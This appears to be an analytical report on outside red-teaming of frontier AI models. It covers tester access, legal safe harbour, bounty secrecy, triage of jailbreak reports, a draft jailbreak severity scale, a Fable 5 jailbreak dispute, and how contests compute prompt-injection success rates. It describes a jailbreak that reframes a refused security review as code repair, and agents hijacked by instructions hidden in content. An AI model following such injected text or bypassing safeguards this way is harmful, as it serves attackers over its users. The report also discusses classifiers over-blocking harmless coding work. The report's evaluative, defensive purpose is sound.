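*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "black-box access" to mean that testers can only send prompts and read the replies, whether or not the developer has switched off the safeguards. Grey-box access also lets them do things like train the model further on their own data or see how the classifier responded to each prompt. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal calculations, which can reveal dangerous abilities that prompting misses.

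Deeper access also creates risks. A tester could work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words, and a leaked list of classifier weaknesses would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and logging their activity. That seems reasonable for a handful of professional evaluators, but it would be much harder with hundreds of bounty hunters.

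Developers still decide how much access to give. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals, training data and internal test results as very limited. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's comparison of nine AI companies, lists the access that expert evaluators received. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave outside evaluators a version of the model without refusal training or filters. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and the written reasoning of the monitoring models. Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each evaluator's subject. Bounty hunters in Google's and Meta's programs, by contrast, get no special access and work from ordinary or test accounts.

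Testers also need enough time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can try known methods and find obvious weaknesses, but they can rarely build new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported allowing between two and three weeks for the models in the *AI Safety Index*.

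Testers sometimes get more help than a real attacker would. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, entrants could read the agent's whole conversation up to the attack and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any extra filters around their models. The results therefore apply to the models rather than the products people use, and an attacker who knew less and faced those filters would probably succeed less often.

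### Why testers need safe harbour

Someone testing a safeguard behaves much like someone trying to misuse the model, and the developer's terms of service usually forbid both. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. It gave no explanation, and he spent hundreds of dollars on replacement accounts.

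Researchers also worry about lawsuits. American law lets companies sue people who use a computer system without authorisation or get around technical locks on copyrighted material. Longpre and colleagues' examples come mostly from ordinary security research, so the risk to AI testers is harder to judge than the risk of losing an account. Few testers can avoid the problem by staying anonymous. In a later survey published with *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues found that only three of twelve systems for reporting AI flaws accepted anonymous reports.

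These fears can distort the evidence. Some researchers choose milder attacks than the ones they think matter most. Others prefer models they can download and test on their own computers, where nobody can suspend their account. As a result, the public may learn more about the weaknesses of downloadable models than about those of the commercial products most people use.

The 2024 paper proposes that developers make two promises. In a legal safe harbour, the developer agrees not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. In a technical safe harbour, it also agrees not to close their accounts, or at least to offer a fair appeal. Testers need both because losing their accounts can stop their work even if the developer has promised not to sue.

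One objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal promise would protect only people who could later show that they had followed the rules. Checking afterwards works for lawsuits but less well for account access, because the model may already have given a dangerous answer by the time anyone reviews the case. Their proposal to let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance therefore seems better suited to biology than an appeal afterwards.

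A developer can waive only its own legal claims against testers. It can't exempt them from laws against generating certain images, for example. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which hosts bounties, told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research.

### Who offers protection now

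Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for such research. Piao and colleagues nevertheless found safe harbour clauses in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others. However, a clause may protect someone who breaks into a server but not someone who jailbreaks a model.

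In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith security research, with good faith judged "in our sole determination". But the policy excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of Anthropic's models. Although Anthropic welcomes emailed reports of jailbreaks, the policy does not clearly promise to protect outsiders who find them. People accepted into its jailbreak bounty are in a better position, because Anthropic has authorised their testing.

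After reading a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained somewhat unclear. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta protects only people who act in good faith and fully comply with its terms, and its AI bounty covers privacy and security flaws. xAI's bounty excludes model behaviour. The institute found no public bounty at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

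In January, HackerOne (2026) published standard wording for such promises, which companies can choose to adopt. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service, agrees not to sue or report the researcher, and agrees to confirm that the research was in good faith if someone else sues. This covers most of the legal protection that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it doesn't explicitly promise to restore a suspended account. It also covers only the adopting company's own systems, so how much it helps depends on which developers adopt it.

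### Who may see the results

Confidentiality terms also differ between programmes, as the *AI Safety Index* shows:

| Programme | Who may join | What testers may disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic jailbreak bounty | Accepted applicants | That the programme exists and that they take part |
| OpenAI biology bounty for GPT-5.5 | Invited people and accepted applicants | No prompts, replies, findings or communications |
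| Google AI bounty | Anyone outside sanctioned places and organisations | Findings, at a time of their choosing, after warning Google |
| Meta AI bounty | Anyone | Findings, after giving Meta reasonable time to investigate |

Secrecy is easier to justify for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws, because a jailbreak is harder to fix completely and may also work on another company's model. This may be why Anthropic forbids bounty participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent.

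But if a jailbreak works on other models, their developers need to know about it, and a tester who has signed Anthropic's agreement needs permission to tell them. For ordinary security flaws, by contrast, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. The *FLARE-AI* survey notes that organisations receiving reports of AI flaws do not pass them on to others by default.

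Secrecy also makes a developer's account of its own bounty almost impossible to check. If the developer announces that nobody won, outsiders can't tell how many people tried or whether the judges rejected a good entry. A tester who thinks the judges were wrong can't publish the attack to prove it. Besides the number of testers and their hours, developers could publish how many reports the judges rejected and why, without revealing any attacks.

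Expert evaluators face milder limits. OpenAI lets them publish findings from tests of released models, but they need its approval to publish findings from pre-release tests. Google DeepMind has the final say over the summaries it publishes of outside tests.

Dziemian and colleagues shared different amounts of their contest data with different groups. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on openly downloadable ones, so it could fix its weaknesses without learning those of its commercial rivals. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received the full dataset. The public got the software for running the test and a sample of 95 attacks, about 1% of the 8,648 that succeeded. The sampled attacks had worked on Qwen, a downloadable Chinese model, but on none of the closed commercial models.

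This arrangement lets two institutes that don't sell models check the results, while keeping the attacks on commercial products private. It is still some way from independent review, because the British institute helped sponsor the contest, and staff from both institutes advised on the scoring and co-wrote the paper. Other researchers can try their own attacks with the software or ask the organisers to run the full set, but they can't reproduce the ranking of models from the 95 published attacks, which were chosen because they failed on the stronger models. Publishing these attacks may also put users of Qwen and similar models at some risk.

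Even so, a similar arrangement would make the biology bounties much easier to trust. Anthropic could try it without changing its agreement with testers, which already lets it share whatever they submit.

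## Checking reports and rating how serious they are

Suppose a pupil sends the developer of the homework chatbot a screenshot of a finished essay and asks for the reward. The developer's reviewers have to repeat the attack, check whether anyone has already reported it, and decide whether the text counts as a finished essay. If it does, they rate how serious the flaw is, engineers repair it, and someone repeats the attack on the repaired version.

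### Repeating the attack and removing duplicates

Reviewers can repeat an attack only if they know exactly what the tester attacked. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and the product the tester used to reach it. They said they also need the tester's location, because laws differ between countries. Most reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. In its ordinary security bounty, Anthropic relies on the tester to provide enough detail to reproduce the problem, and pays nothing for a report that doesn't.

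A report can name the wrong model. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, so a screenshot of a Fable 5 conversation may show text that Opus 4.8 wrote.

Identical reports are easy to remove. In their contest on hijacking AI agents, Dziemian and colleagues computed a hash, a short code derived from the text, for every attack and dropped any attack whose hash had already appeared for the same model and scenario. This method misses near-copies, because changing a single comma gives a completely different hash. If a bounty pays only the first reporter, its reviewers must also decide whether two differently worded prompts exploit the same weakness, and with a language model they may not know what the weakness is.

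### Deciding whether the attack worked

The contest used two automated judges. One was ordinary code that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for example by calling the function that marks a particular email as read. The other was an AI judge that read the agent's final reply and scored it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, one of which was always that the reply gave the user no sign of the attack. The attack passed only if every score exceeded 7. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the code and two used only the AI judge.

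Code and AI judges make different mistakes. Code gives the same verdict every time and can't be manipulated by persuasive text, but it detects only the actions its author anticipated. If an agent archives the important email instead of marking it as read, the code may record a failed attack even though the user still misses the deadline. An AI judge handles unanticipated actions better, but its scores can vary. It also reads text that the attacker has influenced, so an attack that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

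Dziemian and colleagues chose the threshold of 7 from experience in earlier contests and did not tune it on the data from this one. They could have asked people to grade a sample of replies and picked the threshold that best matched those grades. 7 is a reasonable convention, but 6 or 8 might have given a noticeably different number of successes. The criterion about hiding the attack may also favour some models. A model that habitually lists everything it has done will reveal the attack more often, so it will look safer than a model that obeys the attacker just as readily but reports less.

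Small error rates in judging matter because most attacks fail. Contestants sent 67,634 attacks for judging, and 8,648 passed. If the judges wrongly passed 1% of the attacks that should have failed, about 600 of the recorded successes (7%) would be false. The share of false successes could be much larger for the most resistant models, which had few real ones. A persistent contestant could also exploit an inconsistent judge by sending slight variations of a failed attack. If each variation had a 5% chance of wrongly passing, fourteen would give about an even chance that at least one passed.

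There were also errors in the other direction. Contestants made 271,588 attempts and read the agent's reply to each before choosing whether to ask for a verdict, so an attack that worked counted as a failure if the contestant didn't notice.

Reports are harder to judge when the harm lies in what the model tells the user. A reviewer can run a piece of attack code to see whether it works, but nobody should test instructions for a biological weapon that way. A jailbroken model may also give fluent instructions that are wrong, and a reviewer without the right training could mistake them for dangerous help. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) therefore calls for an independent organisation to have outside specialists check the answers that seem to qualify.

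### Reports written by AI

Reviewers have less time to check and rate each report since people began using AI tools to send worthless reports to bounty programmes. Suppose a programme receives 40 reports a month, ten of them real, and each takes an hour to check. Reviewers then spend four hours for every flaw they confirm. If AI tools raise the number of reports to 400 and the number of real ones stays at ten, they spend forty hours. The company will hire more reviewers, take longer to answer or check each report less carefully. If it checks less carefully, it will wrongly reject some real flaws, and it may never learn which ones.

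Requiring reproducible evidence works better than refusing every report written with AI, because AI tools now find real flaws too. It may work especially well for jailbreaks, because a program can run the submitted prompt fifty times on the named model and pass the replies to an AI judge before any person looks at them. Many ordinary software reports, by contrast, can't be checked until somebody rebuilds an unusual set-up. But the automatic check is only as reliable as the AI judge, and it doesn't help with attacks that need a long conversation or several accounts.

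Longer forms once filtered out careless reports. The forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed ranged from seven fields, in OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, in a system run by the research organisation MITRE. More fields speed up triage but discourage people from reporting, though probably much less if they use software to fill in the form.

### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. Testers said they wanted a short form, while the people receiving the reports wanted plenty of detail. The form therefore first asks what kind of flaw the tester has found, then shows only the questions relevant to that kind. It has between 17 and 30 fields, six of them required.

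The FLARE-AI form would standardise the facts testers supply and the categories for describing flaws, tactics and harms. It produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The tester can download the report or send it to several developers, coordination centres and incident databases at once. This would save work when a jailbreak affects several companies' models, since testers must now find and fill in each company's form separately. FLARE-AI also gives guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as child sexual abuse images, because a tester could break the law by attaching it as evidence.

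A worthless report could now reach ten organisations as easily as one. Developers can also ignore the reports they receive. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that developers may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since acknowledging a danger creates a record that could later be used against them in court.

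### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Reviewers who accept a report must then rate how serious the flaw is. For ordinary software they can use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. AI developers have had no shared equivalent for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies grade the reports themselves, often using rubrics that outsiders cannot see.

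At the start of July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor starts by scoring the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
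| Capability gain | The output matches an expert's work or makes experts much faster | Attackers can already do the same with other tools |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work for an unskilled user | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

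If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, Anthropic's term for uplift, the assessor rates it CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. The assessor may raise that level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's published examples of jailbreak ratings. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while a jailbreak that yields only a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

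The upward adjustment exists because adding scores can give odd results. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, as the first one does, a jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly but is as broad, easy and public as possible scores 13. A jailbreak that gives expert-level help with one vulnerability, takes great skill to use and remains secret scores 4, even though that vulnerability might be in very widely used software. Anthropic lists this kind of output as a reason to raise the level, along with jailbreaks that will take a long time to fix and those that get worse when combined with other open flaws.

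CJS scores also depend on discoverability, so a jailbreak scores lower if the tester reports it privately than if the tester posts it online, even though the weakness in the model is the same. That makes sense for deciding how quickly to act, but it means CJS levels don't measure how strong a model's safeguards are.

### Why the same output can fall to zero

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and Anthropic imagines that someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw. It assumes that no other tool could have done so then, and rates the jailbreak as severe. If someone used a jailbreak to get the same finding from a model today, the capability gain would be zero, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell.

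A severity rating therefore goes out of date, and one model's rating depends on what other companies have released. Comparing a jailbreak with the help attackers can already get elsewhere is the right way to measure how much it adds, but it can miss a danger that many models create together. Suppose ten developers release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. Each could correctly say that a jailbreak of its own model adds little because attackers can get the same help from the other nine, yet attackers would still be much better off than before the ten releases.

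0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring method from Mozilla's programme for reporting AI flaws, treats wide availability in nearly the opposite way, rating a jailbreak as more severe the more models it breaks. Its score helps show how many developers need to act, while capability gain measures what an attacker gets from one model.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes four axes. Three roughly match Anthropic's: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the output is and how many people can obtain the technique. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for one reply, a conversation or a long task that an agent carries out by itself. Anthropic has no separate axis for depth, although a model that can carry out a whole attack is surely more dangerous than one that answers a single question.

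Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) draws on experience with software scores to criticise the scale. The author, a founding member of a competing scheme called AIVSS, cites research that found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone works no better than choosing at random. The CVSS severity score does not reflect whether anyone is attacking the flaw or what the affected computer is used for. Similarly, Anthropic's four axes leave out whether the jailbroken model runs a customer service chatbot or can operate a company's live systems.

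That criticism seems strongest for hijacked agents, where the harm depends on what the victim has allowed the agent to do. Someone who jailbreaks a model to write attack code is usually its user and can choose whichever product offers the most freedom.

Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies whose models are being rated own the scale. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and all of these companies develop or sell access to AI models. AIVSS would have a more independent host in OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards, but its founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's effort, which at least makes the criteria for one kind of jailbreak public. They would add appeals to an independent expert and have each company publish how often it overrules the expert.

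### Fable 5 before the export controls

Anthropic had reason to want a severity scale in the summer of 2026, because it had just spent 18 days arguing with the US government about how serious one jailbreak was. On 9 June it had released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with Anthropic's strongest safeguards yet.

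Anthropic said at launch that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, testing the launch version, took only a few hours to build a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, the institute had extended the jailbreak to attacks in which the model used tools over several steps, but it did not get the model to complete a long attack. The institute cautioned that these times don't measure how strong the safeguards are, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

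Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and announced that Fable 5 was "liberated". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. It said that some of the text had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information already publicly available. It added that Pliny had only bypassed the model's conversational refusals, and that separate classifiers guard against the worst dangers.

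Anthropic's reply combines the question of whether a jailbreak occurred with the question of how severe it was, which depends on whether the output helps anyone do harm. Refusal training is a safeguard, so getting past it is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if the result is harmless. On Anthropic's own later scale, what it found would naturally count as a jailbreak at level zero.

### The Amazon report

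The finding that led to the export controls came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and runs the company Luta Security, read their report because Anthropic asked for her opinion. She describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

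On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) gives the administration's case as told by David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating the public model from the cyber abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and according to Sacks, Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon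 is serious almost by definition.

Officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The news outlet Semafor, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when the two discussed the jailbreak.

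In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the order did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic believed the concern stemmed from a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. It argued that withdrawing models over findings like this would stop nearly all new releases, since every developer's safeguards have similar gaps.

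### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the single demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from the output in the Amazon report.

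Moussouris went further and denied that the technique was a bypass. Defenders need a model that can repair code, explain why the repair matters and test it, and in her view no developer can remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. But Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, pointed out that the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to find flaws in someone else's software.

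About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Few of them can have based this on the Amazon report. Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not read it, and she thought she was the only outside expert who had. The signatories knew from daily work what other models could do, which is the relevant comparison, but they couldn't check what Amazon had found.

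Politics makes it harder to read the government's decision as a judgement of risk. Anthropic was then suing the Pentagon in a separate dispute. Sacks denied any connection, while Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the administration's hostility to the company had played a part. Kahn also cites an Axios report that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom an unnamed official called a "radical Democrat", may have worsened the dispute.

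### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information too limited to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix that ended the dispute as a single safety filter tuned to one technique.

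The 99% applies to the technique in the report. It is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle a new technique, or the same one after an attacker has spent a week adapting it.

The repair also made the model less useful. Anthropic already set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and had made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The new classifier flags still more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many, but even a low rate would be noticeable. If the classifier wrongly blocked one coding request in a thousand, a programmer who made 200 requests a day would be affected about once every working week. Before the repair, Moussouris had warned that any attempt at a fix would make the model worse for defenders.

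The repair probably added little safety. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws. The repair therefore does almost nothing to stop an attacker from finding the flaws in the Amazon report. It would be worth its drawbacks only if the same technique could also get Fable 5 to find flaws that Opus 4.8 cannot.

Anthropic also opened a new channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is open to anyone, pays nothing, and requires no confidentiality agreement. Reporters can tell other affected developers and can publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note how different the channel is from Anthropic's biology bounty, and attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the relative size of the risks. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises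 to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms their severity.

### What one bypass shows about danger

The Amazon report showed that Fable 5's safeguards had a gap, but not that the gap led to anything dangerous, because the researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows only that this particular output was not dangerous. The same technique might reveal harder flaws in code that contains them.

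A better test would use code with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. If Fable 5 repaired those flaws when asked in the same way, the technique would unlock some of the abilities the safeguards were supposed to block, and Sacks would have a strong case. If Fable 5 failed to repair them, Anthropic would have a strong case. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither its account nor Moussouris's describes a test like this.

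The disagreement between Anthropic and the government is mostly about capability gain, the first axis of the scale Anthropic later published. Anthropic reads the report as showing a gain of zero or close to it, and a zero would rate the jailbreak CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. Sacks counts whatever Mythos can do as the gain, which would put the jailbreak near the top of the scale. Anthropic thus turned its main argument in the dispute into a rule that overrides the rest of the scale, while it had a large commercial interest in the answer. The rule is still sensible, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new doesn't help them, and OpenAI's bounty had already excluded information that people can easily find with a search engine. Anthropic also gave up the power to lower a score after it is calculated, and Amazon, whose researchers wrote the report, is helping to draft the scale.

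The scale's greater weakness is that a developer can choose which tools and models to compare its own with, and run the comparison itself. CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to do this work through a standing process. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations of it and run it on models from across the industry before rating its severity. If such a process had existed in June, the government could have compared Fable 5 with weaker models before deciding whether to restrict it.

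## What a count of successful attacks shows

Contest organisers usually calculate an attack success rate by dividing the number of confirmed successes by the number of tries. Tries are harder to count than successes. People practise before they submit, give up halfway through a conversation, and send the same idea many times with a word changed, and organisers differ on which of these count as tries. Models that are equally hard to break can therefore have a rate of 3% in one contest and 13% in another.

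### HackAPrompt's two rates

The choice made a very large difference in HackAPrompt, an early public contest in 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 2,800 people tried to make three language models abandon a task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, and instead print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. Entrants could practise on a web page called the playground, and they submitted finished prompts separately for points.

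In the playground, 43,295 of 560,161 prompts (7.7%) worked. Among the formal submissions, 34,641 of 41,596 (83.2%) worked. The challenges and models were the same, but people mostly submitted prompts they had already seen work, so the higher rate describes people who had found an attack rather than people still looking for one.

The scoring rules also affected the counts. Shorter prompts earned more points, so entrants had reason to keep shortening prompts that already worked, and each shorter version that still worked counted as another success. The organisers also doubled the points for beating ChatGPT because it was the hardest target in their own tests. Yet ChatGPT's success rate in the playground was 7.2%, almost the same as the 7.4% for GPT-3, an older model. Entrants chose which challenges to try on each model, so the two rates probably cover different mixtures of easy and hard attempts.

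### Why the 2025 agent contest has a rate of 12.7%

Gray Swan ran a much larger contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as main sponsor and $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, they had to make a medical clerk's assistant disclose another patient's records. Gray Swan (2025) published the number of successes and chats for each model, which total 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 chats, or 3.5%. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the research paper on the same contest, gives an overall rate of 12.7% in its main results table.

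This is because the paper divides successes by the "total number of user sessions per model" instead of by chats. A session can presumably contain several chats. Someone who succeeds only on the last of four chats in one session has a success rate of 25% per chat and 100% per session. If 12.7% is a simple ratio of totals, the contest had about 490,000 sessions, averaging between three and four chats each.

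Part of the gap could also come from how the figures were averaged, which the paper doesn't explain. Giving rarely attacked scenarios the same weight as the others would change the result. Averaging the per-chat rates of the 22 models can't explain the gap, because the highest of those rates is only 6.5%.

The technology news site The Decoder reported that attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time on average, which most readers would take to mean one attempt in eight. Andy Zou, the paper's lead author, divided by the number of chats in a talk later that year, *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025), and reported one policy violation in every 25 chats, or 4%.

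Zou's 100% success rate is also correct. It means that contestants broke every model at least once in every scenario. The rate depends heavily on the size of the contest, because any model that sometimes fails will eventually fail in every scenario if enough people keep trying. It could therefore stay at 100% even if a model became ten times harder to break.

The session rates are more useful for comparisons within the contest. Attacks hidden in content that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Unless the two kinds of session differed greatly in length, this nearly fivefold difference probably reflects a real weakness.

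### The 2026 prompt-injection contest

In the 2026 contest on hijacking agents, Dziemian and colleagues logged 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. They divide by all attempts, which gives an overall success rate of 3.2%. Dividing by only the attacks that contestants sent for judging would have given 12.8%.

| Contest | What counts as a try | Successes | Tries | Rate |
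|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | A practice prompt | 43,295 | 560,161 | 7.7% |
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | A formal submission | 34,641 | 41,596 | 83.2% |
| Agent contest, 2025 | A chat | 62,137 | 1,797,957 | 3.5% |
| Agent contest, 2025 | A user session | Over 62,000 | About 490,000, if 12.7% is a ratio of totals | 12.7% |
| Prompt-injection contest, 2026 | A chat | 8,648 | 271,588 | 3.2% |
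| Prompt-injection contest, 2026 | An attack sent for judging | 8,648 | 67,634 | 12.8% |

Attack success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, over about 12,000 attempts, to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, over about 19,600 attempts. Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%.

A second measure is the number of scenarios in which anyone succeeded. The final results cover 37 of the 41 scenarios, because the organisers left out a pilot round. Contestants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and Opus 4.5 in 13. They also broke DeepSeek V3.1 in all 29 scenarios they could try, which excluded some because the model can't read images. This measure has the same problem as the 100% in the 2025 contest, because it can only rise as people keep trying. But unlike the average rate, it shows that the weaknesses of Opus 4.5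 were concentrated in about a third of the scenarios.

Comparisons between models also depend on what counts as a successful attack. An attack usually counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply showed no sign of it in about half of those. The published figures imply that Opus 4.5 took the action in roughly 2% of attempts, and that its reply showed no sign of it in about a quarter of those. Gemini's official rate of successful attacks is 17 times Opus's, but the ratio would have been about eight if the organisers had counted every harmful action.

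### A hundred tries at 0.5%

An attacker can try more than once. Suppose every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same 0.5% chance of working, whatever had happened before. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

and in 1,000 attempts it would be over 99%. A rate that sounds negligible for one attempt therefore offers little protection against somebody persistent.

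The same arithmetic can make an ordinary attack look unusually effective. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreaking method and 31% for another. The first method drew 392 replies to each harmful request and, in effect, counted a success if any of them complied, while the second got one reply per request. A request with a 1% chance of success on each reply has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. In a separate test, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 harmful requests from another study that had compared 17 published jailbreaks, and put each request 50 times to Llama 2, a small open model, with no jailbreak and a very high randomness setting. At least one reply complied for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, though with a different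 judge.

The 39% still isn't a good forecast of what a real attacker would achieve, because the attempts in a contest aren't all equally likely to succeed. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed on one scenario in ten, and none succeed on the others. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but someone who makes 100 attempts on a scenario picked at random has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If they can choose the weak scenario, their chance is more than 99%.

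Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in their own experiment when they varied Llama 2's randomness settings. About 20% of individual replies complied under nearly all the settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 replies rose as the settings became more random, because more requests then had some chance of working. Two systems with the same average rate can therefore differ greatly in the share of requests that succeed after repeated tries.

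Contestants also learn, which pushes the result the other way. They read the agent's reply, change the attack and try again, so later attempts are usually better informed. After a success, the next attempt is much more likely to work because the contestant can reuse most of the text. So 39% could be far too high or far too low for any given person.

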